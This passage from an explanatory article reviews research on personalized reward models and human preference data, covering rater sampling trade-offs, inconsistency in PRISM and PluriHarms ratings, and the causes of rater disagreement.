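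Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles new raters differently. A neural network takes a few of a rater's choices and produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that summarize the rater's tastes. The reward model then uses those numbers to score responses. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce Poddar's test on raters who were already in the training data, and the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 61.61% for reward features and 61.49% for variational preference learning.

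None of these figures measure how well reward features predict real individuals' choices. The simulated raters always chose the response that best matched their tastes. Real people are less consistent, so they would probably need to supply more than 30 choices. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the raters and collected 50 choices from each new rater. Personalization matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but the researchers had first removed comparisons on which nearly all the raters agreed.

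Developers also have to decide whether to collect more choices per rater or recruit more raters. In Barreto and colleagues' analysis, the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error in the whole population depends on

(variation within raters / n + variation between raters) / m

where m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices from each. More choices per rater reduce only the first kind of variation. If the two kinds are equal, 3,000 choices from 100 raters give a typical sampling error about four times as large as one choice from each of 3,000 raters.

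For a fixed budget, one choice per rater is therefore best under the formula. But the formula measures only how well the training data represent the population. To learn how raters differ, a model needs repeated choices from each one, so Community Alignment, with a median of 67 comparisons per rater, is better suited to personal reward models than PRISM, with 19.

### Whether raters stand by their judgments

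A personal reward model is useful only if the person would make similar choices again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They used a language model to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

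Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave clearly different scores to the same prompt and response. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the proportions don't describe PRISM ratings in general.

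Inconsistent scores also don't always mean inconsistent preferences. PRISM participants moved a slider without seeing the number, so someone might score every response 15 points higher on one day than on another. That would count as inconsistency in this test, but it wouldn't change which response the person preferred.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict in PluriHarms. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the others. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency was associated with more lenient ratings, so its effect did not simply average out as random noise would.

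The 18.6% figure doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Consistency and harshness may be linked partly because of the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 can't contradict themselves by much. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so a developer would need to compare random removal with filtering before attributing all the changes to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models.

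Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency, so developers can't solve the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. The repeat-question method described earlier is a more direct way to identify inconsistent raters.

### What disagreement can still reveal

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreement between raters reflects individual taste. They obtained the separate judgments behind two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences.

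Three of the authors read 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A disagreement could have more than one.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Raters with the same values can still disagree if they interpret an unclear prompt, or the word "helpful," differently. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server," one chatbot described itself as a database and another displayed a command prompt. A clearer prompt would remove this kind of disagreement, but a personal reward model might treat it as a difference in taste.

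These causes are plausible, but they are inferences from the texts. A difference in length between two answers might explain why raters disagreed, but reading the answers can't show whether someone who chose the shorter one would choose it again.

Some people who choose different responses may be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysian participants accept or reject each of three responses instead of picking a winner. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three people assigned to the prompt accepted more than one of the same responses. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result is therefore better evidence that people find many responses acceptable than that they agree about which ones.

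Inconsistent choices can also contain information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. They also address the objection that existing models could handle inconsistency by adding separate noise levels for raters and items. They reply that a noise level doesn't distinguish a weak preference from an answer that has no opinion behind it or that depends on the wording.

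Averaging many choices from a rater who leans toward response A makes that lean clearer. It doesn't help if the wording of the question pushes most raters in the same direction. In that case, the developer needs to ask the question in several ways and check whether the same people still prefer the same response.
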